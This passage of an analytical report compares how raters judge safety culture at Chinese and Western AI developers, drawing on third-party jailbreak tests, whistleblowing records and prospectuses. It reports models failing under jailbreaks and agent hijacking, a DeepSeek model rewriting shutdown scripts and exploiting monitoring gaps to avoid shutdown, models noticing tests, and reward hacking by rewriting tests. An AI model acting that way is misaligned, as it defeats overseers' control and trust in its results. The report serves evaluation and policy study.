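Other information about Z.ai was more favourable. The Future of Life Institute credited the company with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and for reducing threats from the models it uses internally. It also found some safety research built into Z.ai's products and called the company more transparent than its Chinese peers. Companies rarely publish much about their internal use of models, so a rater who relied only on public documents could easily have missed Z.ai's precautions there.

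Z.ai's remaining gaps are also more informative than DeepSeek's. Z.ai had 16 questions in which to describe how it treats staff who raise concerns, and the institute still found no clear whistleblowing channel or governance structure. DeepSeek's gaps are harder to interpret because it might have a policy that no foreigner has read.

A company's response to one rater is a poor guide to how it will respond to others. Z.ai ignored Stanford's request in 2025 but answered the Future of Life Institute in 2026. DeepSeek commented on Stanford's draft but did not answer the institute. Anthropic did not write a report for Stanford but answered the institute's survey.

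### Ratings of agents and safety frameworks

Raters can also record missing information without treating it as a "no". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. The researchers wrote "None" only where they confirmed that something did not exist, and "None found" where they found no public information.

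Staufer and colleagues found a safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China. They used only public information, so the other four companies may have unpublished frameworks. The 30 developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 sent substantive comments.

Missing safety information was also common outside China. The researchers looked for public information on eight safety fields per agent, 240 in total, and found none for 135. Only 40 of the fields were for Chinese agents, so at least 95 of the 200 fields for the other agents were empty.

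Ratings of published safety frameworks leave out DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai because these companies have no framework to rate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. A reader could conclude that Cohere has the worst safety commitments of any developer, although a company with no framework, such as DeepSeek, would score zero on the same criteria.

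The median score was 18%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. A yes-or-no indicator for having a framework therefore gives a developer full credit even if the framework has little in it. If Z.ai published a framework as weak as Cohere's, a rater would still know little about whether anyone at Z.ai could stop a launch.

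## Tests of released models

DeepSeek discloses little about safety, but outsiders can download its models and test them. They can test closed Western models with the same questions, though they need paid access.

Outside tests fill a large gap because Chinese developers publish few safety results of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have tested others privately.

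Outside tests also correct for selective reporting. DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, committed to its benchmarks in advance and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These tests measured ability, but a developer has just as much reason to pick flattering safety tests.

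Testing only partly makes up for unequal disclosure, though. Outsiders can't test models that a developer keeps for internal use, and tests of released models don't show whether the developer ran similar tests before launch. Closed models are also harder to examine. CAISI measured the hacking ability of American models using versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. A tester in Beijing could run DeepSeek's weights without any outer filters but could not do the same with Claude. In this respect, Chinese developers are easier to inspect than most Western ones.

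### American and British tests

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak to get past the models' safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.

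In May 2026, the American research nonprofit FAR.AI tested DeepSeek's next generation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every direct request. Under deliberate attack, its safeguards failed 98–100% of the time in every domain, and its answers were almost as capable as its ordinary work. A rater who made only direct requests would have given it full marks. The study covered only DeepSeek, so it doesn't show how much better a Western model would have done.

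Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. It also resisted longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI tailored to each model, though not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak.

But GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws. None of the requests was openly malicious. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, so a rater relying on the company's documents would have missed both the model's strengths and its weaknesses.

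CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. They used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable comparison models achieved it on an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes it as helping "without pushback".

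A model's danger depends on both its ability and its safeguards. A more capable model that refuses nine requests in ten may still give a persistent attacker more help than K3, which refuses almost nothing but fails at the hardest steps. Refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of total danger, but better evidence of what the developer tried to prevent.

### Concordia AI's tests

Concordia AI, the Beijing social enterprise, regularly compares Chinese and Western models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform launched in November 2025 with models from 15 developers. The platform covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. It gives models separate capability and safety scores and a Risk Index for each area.

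The first report, which Concordia AI summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, did not find a simple divide between countries. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, hacking, biological and chemical risk spiked early and then declined. xAI had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk, and Tencent's Hunyuan models had a steep rise in biological risk. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Safeguards against biological misuse were poor across the industry. On one benchmark, 35% of models refused fewer than a fifth of the harmful questions.

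Concordia AI reported in May 2026, in its first-quarter edition, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Models can become riskier simply by becoming more capable, so a rising index doesn't necessarily mean that developers have become less careful.

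Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It covers the platform's four areas plus harmful manipulation, and tests the model with and without guardrails (additional protections around the model).

DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous abilities than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and could make certain laboratory tasks easier for people without the relevant knowledge.

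The model's safety had improved substantially since the previous version, but deliberate attempts to defeat its safeguards still lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. To avoid being shut down, the model also rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

A Chinese safety group had reported similarly mixed results in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) says the model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

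### China's state-linked tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also tests models, separately from the assessments that companies file with the internet regulator. In July 2025, CAICT rated 15 open-weight coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. It placed one in "controllable risk" (its best category), three in low risk, nine in medium risk and two in high risk.

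CAICT published the details that November, according to AI Safety in China. In the tests, non-experts who asked for code in plain language got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attacks on their safeguards. When asked to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

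A foreign rater can't match most of these results to a company, because CAICT anonymised most of what it reported, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. At least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been medium or high risk, since 11 of the 15 models were and only six came from other companies. DeepSeek's two models could account for both high-risk ratings or neither, and Z.ai's four could all have been in the two best categories.

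CAICT names the model in some of its published results. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories. More often, CAICT describes a model without naming it. For example, it reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% under attack.

CAICT's regular benchmark narrowed before it expanded. The first version, in April 2024, included questions about seeking power and hostility to humanity. The first-quarter 2025 update covered only hallucination, meaning made-up answers. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* includes the results for 15 models, all of which hallucinated more than 10% of the time.

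In February 2026, CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which adds tests for deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse, and agent safety. The first results covered agents that run on a user's device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT scheduled another round for June and July, with certificates and public results to follow, but the categories it announced for the first half of the year left out much of the new benchmark.

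Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had also started building a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. If the authorities name companies in the results, the benchmark could be more useful to a foreign rater than any of CAICT's tests so far.

### Whether the tests are fair

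A fair comparison has to ask both models the same questions in the same languages, because language alone can change the result. In late 2025, CAISI measured how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and found a rate of about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who used only English would have called the model relatively uncensored. Refusals of weapons questions may vary less between languages, but a careful rater would ask them in both Chinese and English to check.

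The two sides also disagree about which answers are unsafe. Colville explains in *_China_Chatbot_26* that the regulator's question bank includes topics that only the Party considers dangerous. Colville asked DeepSeek's R1-0528 five times to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. It gave a stock reply that followed the Party line three times, and twice gave a fuller, fairly neutral answer that recommended the World Uyghur Congress, an outspoken critic of the Chinese government. The fuller answers would probably fail the regulator's standards. CAISI would be more likely to object to the stock reply, since it counted repeating misleading Party narratives as a shortcoming of DeepSeek's models.

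European testers also judge models by political values. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* contains a preliminary ranking of models by respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of social harm. DeepSeek V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 73, eight points behind the leader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek therefore doesn't necessarily do badly when a Western tester defines safety in political terms.

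CAICT says that Chinese tests concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intent. But some Chinese testers define danger in much the same way as Western ones. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and Western models for risks such as hacking, biological weapons and self-replication, and did not count politically sensitive answers as a risk. It updated that work in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). A rater comparing Chinese and Western developers should likewise score political content separately, if at all.

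Open weights make the comparison harder. In its assessment of GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' outer filters on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, as they would run for someone who had downloaded them. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the Chinese companies' hosted services might have given different results.

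Filters can make a large difference. In Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, guardrails improved resistance to attacks by 18 to 47 points, depending on the area, and helped most with biological risks. Filters may therefore account for some of the gap that CAISI found between GLM-5.2 and the American models. But missing filters can't fully explain DeepSeek's results, because FAR.AI's attacks on V4 Pro succeeded almost every time even through the company's official API. The consumer app may be better protected, since Chinese companies put extra controls on their apps and websites.

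Whether CAISI's set-up is fair depends on what the rater wants to know. It is the right one for estimating what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, though if anything it understates the risk, because people can train the refusals out of an open-weight model entirely. It is less fair as a measure of how carefully Z.ai runs its own chatbot, which a rater should assess by testing both companies' hosted services. To compare how well each company trains its models to refuse, a rater could test GLM-5.2 against an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, with no filters on either.

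Each tester also has a funder, and some have an obvious interest in the result. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That is a good reason to check CAISI's methods, but CAISI later praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which suggests that it doesn't only look for faults.

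DeepSeek paid for Concordia AI's test, as Stan reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026). Concordia AI says that the two agreed on the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings. The unflattering shutdown results make this easier to believe. Still, Concordia AI may want more work from Chinese developers, and a developer that expected terrible results could choose not to order a test. CAICT recruits companies through the AI Industry Alliance, and they may take part only if their results are anonymous.

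CAISI, FAR.AI and Concordia AI all found that DeepSeek's safeguards failed under deliberate attack, and CAICT found the same weakness in Chinese coding models as a group. Because these testers have different sponsors and different reasons to exaggerate, American bias is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's bad results.

The shutdown results are less reliable because models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Concordia AI saw this often on its shutdown benchmark and advises interpreting the results cautiously. The 40% figure could be too low if the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or too high if it treated the exercise as a game.

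### What a weak safeguard says about culture

A developer may have weak safeguards because safety is a low priority, because it has little money or staff for them, or because it has decided to release the weights and sees little point in refusals that users can remove. A single test can't show which reason applies, but a series of tests can give some indication.

The best evidence that a developer gives safety low priority is a known weakness it leaves in place. FAR.AI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro still had a vulnerability that people had shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. Testing the new model against publicly known attacks should have revealed it before launch. Either DeepSeek didn't run that test or it did and launched anyway, and neither reflects well on its safety culture in the spring of 2026.

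DeepSeek seems to have done better since then. Concordia AI found substantial improvements in the later version, although its scores aren't comparable with FAR.AI's. Commissioning an outside test and letting the tester publish unwelcome results is also a better sign of culture than any refusal rate. But judging by its name, the tested version probably dates from 13 August, and the report came out on 26 November, so the report doesn't show that DeepSeek would have delayed a release over a bad result. Moonshot may have changed its approach as well, since Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October, three months after the joint British and American test, that Kimi was curbing cyber offence.

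Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than any other open-weight model CAISI tested. A small company can evidently build good protection of at least one kind, so limited resources are a weaker excuse for poor safeguards than they seem. Z.ai did much better at preventing hijacking, which harms the customer using the agent, than at preventing help with biological weapons, which harms everyone else. This may be because Z.ai puts more effort into the safety its customers ask for, but resistance to hijacking could also be a by-product of training the model to follow its user's instructions well.

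The decision to release weights is harder to judge. A developer could reasonably conclude that refusals in an open-weight model offer little protection and put little effort into them. It would then have more reason to test for dangerous abilities before release and to withhold the weights if the results were bad. Tests of the finished model don't show whether the developer did this or whether anyone argued about it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, but it may have done so out of caution or to get paying customers first.

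### Where tests and grades disagree

The table compares scores on AIR-Bench, the refusal benchmark, with overall scores in the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected the AIR-Bench scores as one of the Index's 35 indicators, so the two columns are not fully independent.

| Developer | AIR-Bench (maximum 1) | AI Safety Index (an A is 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.93 | 2.31 |
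| Anthropic | 0.90 | 2.67 |
| Alibaba | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.74 | 2.08 |
| Meta | 0.71 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | 0.55 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| xAI | 0.40 | 1.17 |

OpenAI and Anthropic are at the top of both columns, and DeepSeek is second from the bottom in both. Alibaba is third on the test and last in the Index. The rank correlation between the columns is about 0.45, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Without Alibaba, it rises to about 0.71. Eight companies are too few for a precise estimate, but the document-based grades appear to track model behavior reasonably well for most developers and badly for Alibaba.

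Alibaba's high score on AIR-Bench doesn't prove that its F for Risk Assessment in the Summer 2026 Index is wrong, because the benchmark mostly rewards refusing plainly improper requests. V4 Pro also refused every direct request from FAR.AI, but it failed almost completely under attack. To challenge the grade, a rater would need to know how well Alibaba's models resist similar attacks and whether the company checked this before release.

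The scores can also move in opposite directions. Z.ai's AIR-Bench score rose from 0.55 in late 2025 to 0.94 in the next edition, while its overall score in the Index fell. Part of the rise may be due to a change of model, since the earlier test used GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller version of Z.ai's flagship. But both changes could easily be real, because a model can get better at refusing harmful requests while its developer still commissions no outside tests.

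## Testimony, leaks and Chinese-language records

Testimony from staff is the most direct evidence of safety culture a rater can get. An employee who attended the launch meetings for GLM-5.2 could say whether anyone at Z.ai argued against releasing it, which tests of the model can't show. Staff at Western developers have provided a fair amount of testimony through resignations, lawsuits and leaks, but staff at Chinese developers have provided very little.

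### What Western staff have revealed

The Future of Life Institute keeps a record of such cases for the Index's reviewers. Its entry for OpenAI covers resignations over safety, public disputes about contracts that stopped departing staff from criticising the company and let it take back their equity, and a June 2024 campaign for a "right to warn". In January 2026, OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. Outsiders can't tell whether her opposition was connected to her firing.

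An AI engineer has taken Google to a British employment tribunal, alleging that it dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google denies the allegation. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Anonymous insiders at xAI leaked documents about a project in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train Grok.

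These three cases concern military contracts, a memoir and privacy, so they reveal little about how the companies handle a dangerous test result. But they show how managers treat people who object, and an engineer with a safety concern would probably notice.

The Western record also has gaps, because it leaves out people who sign non-disparagement agreements and keep to them. Anthropic publicly gave up such clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, so the absence of reported incidents there since mid-2025 is better evidence that none occurred than the same absence would be at Meta.

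### What Chinese staff have revealed

The clearest Chinese case, from Alibaba in 2021, does not involve AI. After Alibaba ignored her internal complaints, an employee known as Ms Zhou accused her manager and a client of sexual assault in a post that spread across the company's intranet and Chinese social media. The company fired the manager. That November it also fired Zhou, for "spreading false information" and "damaging the company's reputation", and it dismissed ten other employees who had publicised the case internally. A vice president who had resigned over the scandal then sued her for defamation.

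The case is still relevant to Alibaba's safety culture because an AI engineer whose warnings went unanswered would face the same choice as Zhou, and would know what happened to her and to the colleagues who spread her story. But it is five years old, and the Future of Life Institute recommends giving evidence from the past two years twice the weight of older cases.

The institute found no public record of retaliation, disputes over gag clauses or leaks at DeepSeek or Z.ai. This finding may be incomplete, since the story about DeepSeek's unpublished risk evaluations came from unnamed sources. People in the industry talk to Chinese reporters about other subjects. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, relays a report by the Chinese business outlet LatePost, also from unnamed sources, that the pay of the researcher ByteDance hired could average 100 million yuan ($14.7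 million) a year. A rater who reads only English misses such stories unless a foreign outlet picks them up.

Chinese staff have several reasons to keep quiet about safety. The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that China has no regulatory framework to protect whistleblowers, especially in AI safety. California's SB 53, by contrast, protects certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

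Speaking to a foreigner carries the added risk of breaching China's vague secrecy laws. Going public at home isn't safe either, because the government censors traditional media and online platforms, as Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* describes. Zhou's post shows that a complaint can still spread widely, though one about a nationally celebrated AI company might not stay online as long. Any limits on foreign travel would also give staff fewer chances to talk privately with researchers abroad.

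Staff at both Chinese and Western developers have financial reasons not to criticise their employers. The DeepSeek researcher's reported pay depends on the value of stock options, and OpenAI's old contracts put departing employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company.

### How missing testimony affects the grades

A shortage of testimony can help a developer, because reviewers can only mark it down for incidents they know about. Suppose half of all developers have punished an employee for raising concerns, and 60% of those cases become public in the United States but only 10% in China. The chance that a developer with a clean public record has punished someone is then 29% in the United States and 47% in China. A reviewer who treats the two records as equally reassuring favours the Chinese developer.

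The table shows the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 grades for Governance and Accountability, with three parts of the evidence for them. The policy score averages 29 features of a whistleblowing system, such as anonymous reporting and a right of appeal.

| Developer | Whistleblowing policy (of 10) | Cases on record | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | None since mid-2025 | B |
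| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Retaliation complaints, dissent over military work | C- |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Disputed dismissal, earlier resignations and gag clauses | C |
| Meta | 4.7 | Enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | Leak about staff recordings | F |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | Dismissal of Zhou and ten colleagues | D- |
| Mistral | 0.5 | None | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | None | F |
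| Z.ai | 0.0 | None | F |

Reviewers wrote that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies. They disagreed about how much weight to give the lack of reported incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral.

The clean records did not help the Chinese companies much. Alibaba had a documented case of retaliation and still got a better grade than DeepSeek and Z.ai, probably because its published code of ethics promises not to punish people who report violations. Even if DeepSeek's whole governance score came from the absence of incidents, this added at most about 0.12 points to its overall score.

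Western developers may have lost slightly more points by being easier to observe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have almost the same policy score, but their grades are 1.3 points apart. Some of that gap must come from differences other than Google's record, since Anthropic publishes its policy and has an independent trust that can appoint directors. Even if the whole gap were due to Google's record, it would have lowered Google DeepMind's overall score by only about 0.2 points, far less than its lead over the Chinese developers.

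The policy scores are biased in the opposite direction, because the institute gave zero points wherever it found no information. This probably hurts DeepSeek at least as much as its clean record helps it.

Z.ai has less of an excuse. It skipped the whole whistleblowing section of the institute's survey but answered detailed questions about its internal use of models. For example, it reported that it logs all inputs and outputs from that use and keeps them for at least 30 days. It could presumably have described a reporting channel too, if it had one.

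Mistral has no reported incidents despite working in a country with a free press, so repression may not explain the silence from Chinese developers. Age and size also matter, because young companies have had less time to get into disputes with former staff and small ones have fewer staff. Google's entry includes a sales employee's complaint, which a judge later dismissed, that a manager boasted to clients about his sex life. A rater comparing safety cultures should leave out such cases and count only those in which someone raised a safety concern.

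### Interviews and fieldwork

Foreign researchers can also ask people in private. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, did so at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He concluded that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and not as a research priority of their own. Contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice means security and information control. Misuse for biological or chemical weapons got little attention, and loss of control over AI was largely absent from developers' priorities.

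This fits the other evidence well, including DeepSeek's published list of risks, which overlaps heavily with the regulators' list. But Graylin doesn't say who made these remarks or how many people did, so readers can't tell how many of them worked for developers, or for which developers. People who meet foreign visitors at a conference are more likely to be executives and policy staff than the engineers who run safety tests. The word "generally" may also cover companies that differ as much as Anthropic and xAI do.

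Some of the remarks served the speakers' interests. Several people argued that American chip restrictions harm safety because developers short of computing power test less thoroughly. That may be true, but companies that want more chips also have a reason to say it. A shortage doesn't fully excuse weaker testing either, because what a developer chooses to cut reflects its safety culture.

Part of Graylin's account allows a rough check on how much such conversations reveal. Leaders of Chinese developers said that they faced no government pressure to stop releasing open weights. Yet Reuters had reported earlier that month that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Graylin suggests that the developers may not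 have known about the plans, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the proposed limits may have been narrower than a general move to closed models. The leaders may also have preferred not to tell a foreigner about a sensitive meeting. Raters should be equally careful with what such leaders say about safety.

Paul Triolo, another Asia Society fellow at the same conference, was more positive. He described a growing network of Chinese safety institutes and wrote that the Shanghai AI Laboratory treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo wrote mostly about institutes and Graylin about companies. Triolo also found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

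*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It finds that influential scientists and former officials appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. But it studies the association that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes, and concern among government advisers is weak evidence of concern among the people who decide when DeepSeek launches a model.

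Graylin's finding also lacks a Western comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and others updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so a visitor who spoke privately to their staff might hear complaints about compliance too.

### Stock-exchange records

Even specialists can overlook Chinese records. ChinAI once concluded that the state-linked institute CAICT had narrowed its safety benchmark to focus heavily on made-up answers, but published a correction after finding CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. A rater with no Chinese speakers on staff is likely to miss much more.

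Some of the most useful records are in English, though, because Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish long prospectuses for investors. Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet had to do this. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* says the two were the first pure AI companies to go public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes the prospectuses as a new view into the companies' safety narratives.

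The word "narratives" fits most of what Z.ai wrote. ChinaTalk found that the company presented itself as the only major Chinese developer that cares deeply about safety as people abroad understand it. That statement is not very convincing from a company that had not kept its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. But it does suggest that Z.ai expects investors to value a reputation for safety, which weakens the argument that Chinese developers gain nothing commercially from disclosure.

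Z.ai's IPO prospectus also warned investors about the burden of complying with six Chinese AI regulations, according to The Biggish's *Zhipu AI IPO prospectus flags compliance burden from six Chinese AI regulations*. That matches what Graylin heard in Shanghai. But lawyers put every legal risk they can think of into a prospectus, so the warning is poor evidence of how Z.ai's engineers feel about the rules.

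In its prospectus, MiniMax discloses at least one of its practices, outsourcing content moderation. Outsourcing isn't necessarily careless, but a rater would want to know who at MiniMax checks the contractors' work.

MiniMax earns the largest share of its revenue from Talkie, a companion app called Xingye in China, which had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. The company told investors it looks forward to a time when "everyone has an AI companion that truly knows them". ChinaTalk found some acknowledgement of the legal risks to shareholders from misuse of companions, but otherwise an optimistic view of people's emotional ties to chatbots. Around the same time, Chinese regulators were drafting rules on emotional dependence and risks to children. At least in what it told investors, MiniMax showed less concern about its best-selling product than regulators did.

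A draft of the prospectus also has a passage headed "Alignment with humans", which explains training from human feedback. MiniMax lists this training as a technical advance, alongside longer context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once). The method is common, so finding this passage in a keyword search for "alignment" is not evidence that MiniMax tests for severe risks.

Listed companies must also report every year, which makes it easier to check whether they keep their promises. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has a 22-page corporate governance report and a 31-page sustainability report. Under Hong Kong's governance code, listed companies should have a whistleblowing policy or explain why they don't, so a rater who found no such policy on Z.ai's website should also check its annual report.

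### Recent safety steps by Chinese developers

Between August and October 2026, several Chinese developers took or described steps that earlier ratings could not have included. These steps differ a lot in how much they show.

ByteDance has reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the top level of the company, alongside its main AI research team and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The technology news site TechNode reports that a former TikTok executive leads the department and that it grew out of a data team set up in 2023. Its listed tasks are finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards and checking quality. They don't include testing models for dangerous abilities. If the report is correct, the reorganisation is a real change, but so far it is evidence of data management, and safety appears only in the department's name.

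Raters could easily give ByteDance too much credit for this. The Index's reviewers slightly raised Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades for Safety Frameworks because both companies have dedicated safety teams. A better indicator would be whether such a team has ever delayed a launch.

DeepSeek has described how it limits reward hacking by its agents, according to Concordia AI's October newsletter. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes. Outsiders could partly check DeepSeek's account of this practice by downloading the model and giving it tasks on which cheating is easy.

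The account would be new for DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute counted 46 technical papers on severe risks from Anthropic up to May 2026, 4 from Alibaba and none from DeepSeek or Z.ai. But a developer has a strong commercial reason to stop its agents from cheating, because customers want programs that work. Research on reward hacking is therefore weaker evidence of safety culture than research on a danger that customers would never notice.

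Moonshot has reportedly limited Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and raters can test those limits directly. In July, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the joint American and British test. Repeating that test on the current service would show what has changed. The limits can't affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August is the most informative of these steps because Z.ai held something back. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that the company first gave access to selected partners and delayed the open release of the weights. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told them that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety to justify such a delay.

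Z.ai had a plausible safety reason for the delay. It published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. If a model can find that many flaws, a delay gives maintainers time to fix them before attackers get the same tool. Z.ai also offered to scan maintainers' code for bugs and restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners.

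There are two other possible explanations, one commercial and one political. Z.ai's main business is selling access to its models, so holding back free downloads costs it less than delaying the paid service would, and may even bring in customers. Z.ai was also one of the three companies that the commerce ministry reportedly consulted in July about restricting access from abroad. A company under that kind of pressure might well prefer to describe a delay as its own safety decision.

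The delay counts as a practice whatever its motive, and few other Chinese developers have shown anything comparable. The protections Z.ai announced with it are only statements until someone tests them. They include systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring don't come with a downloaded copy. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it won't be able to control how people modify the model once the weights are public.

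The delay would be stronger evidence of safety culture if Z.ai tied the weights' release to a result, such as the share of the listed flaws that maintainers had fixed. If it just waited a few weeks, competitors and customers may have influenced the date more than the safety team did.

### Staff surveys

An employee survey would measure safety culture more directly than any of these records. The Future of Life Institute's standard for a good reporting culture includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". Its Index grades nine Chinese and Western developers but contains no results from such a survey for any of them.

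A survey covering both Chinese and Western developers would be hard to run. Employees in Hangzhou might not trust a foreign nonprofit's promise of anonymity, and many would have good reason to give answers that wouldn't get them into trouble. American employees bound by confidentiality agreements might also hesitate to respond. Companies that expected bad results could refuse to take part.

Raters could start with former employees, who have less to lose than current ones, though equity and old contracts may still restrain them. Those who left unhappy may be more eager to talk. Researchers who have worked for both a Chinese and a Western developer would be especially useful, because they could describe what happened in each place when a test result threatened to delay a launch.

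## How other fields compare organisations across countries

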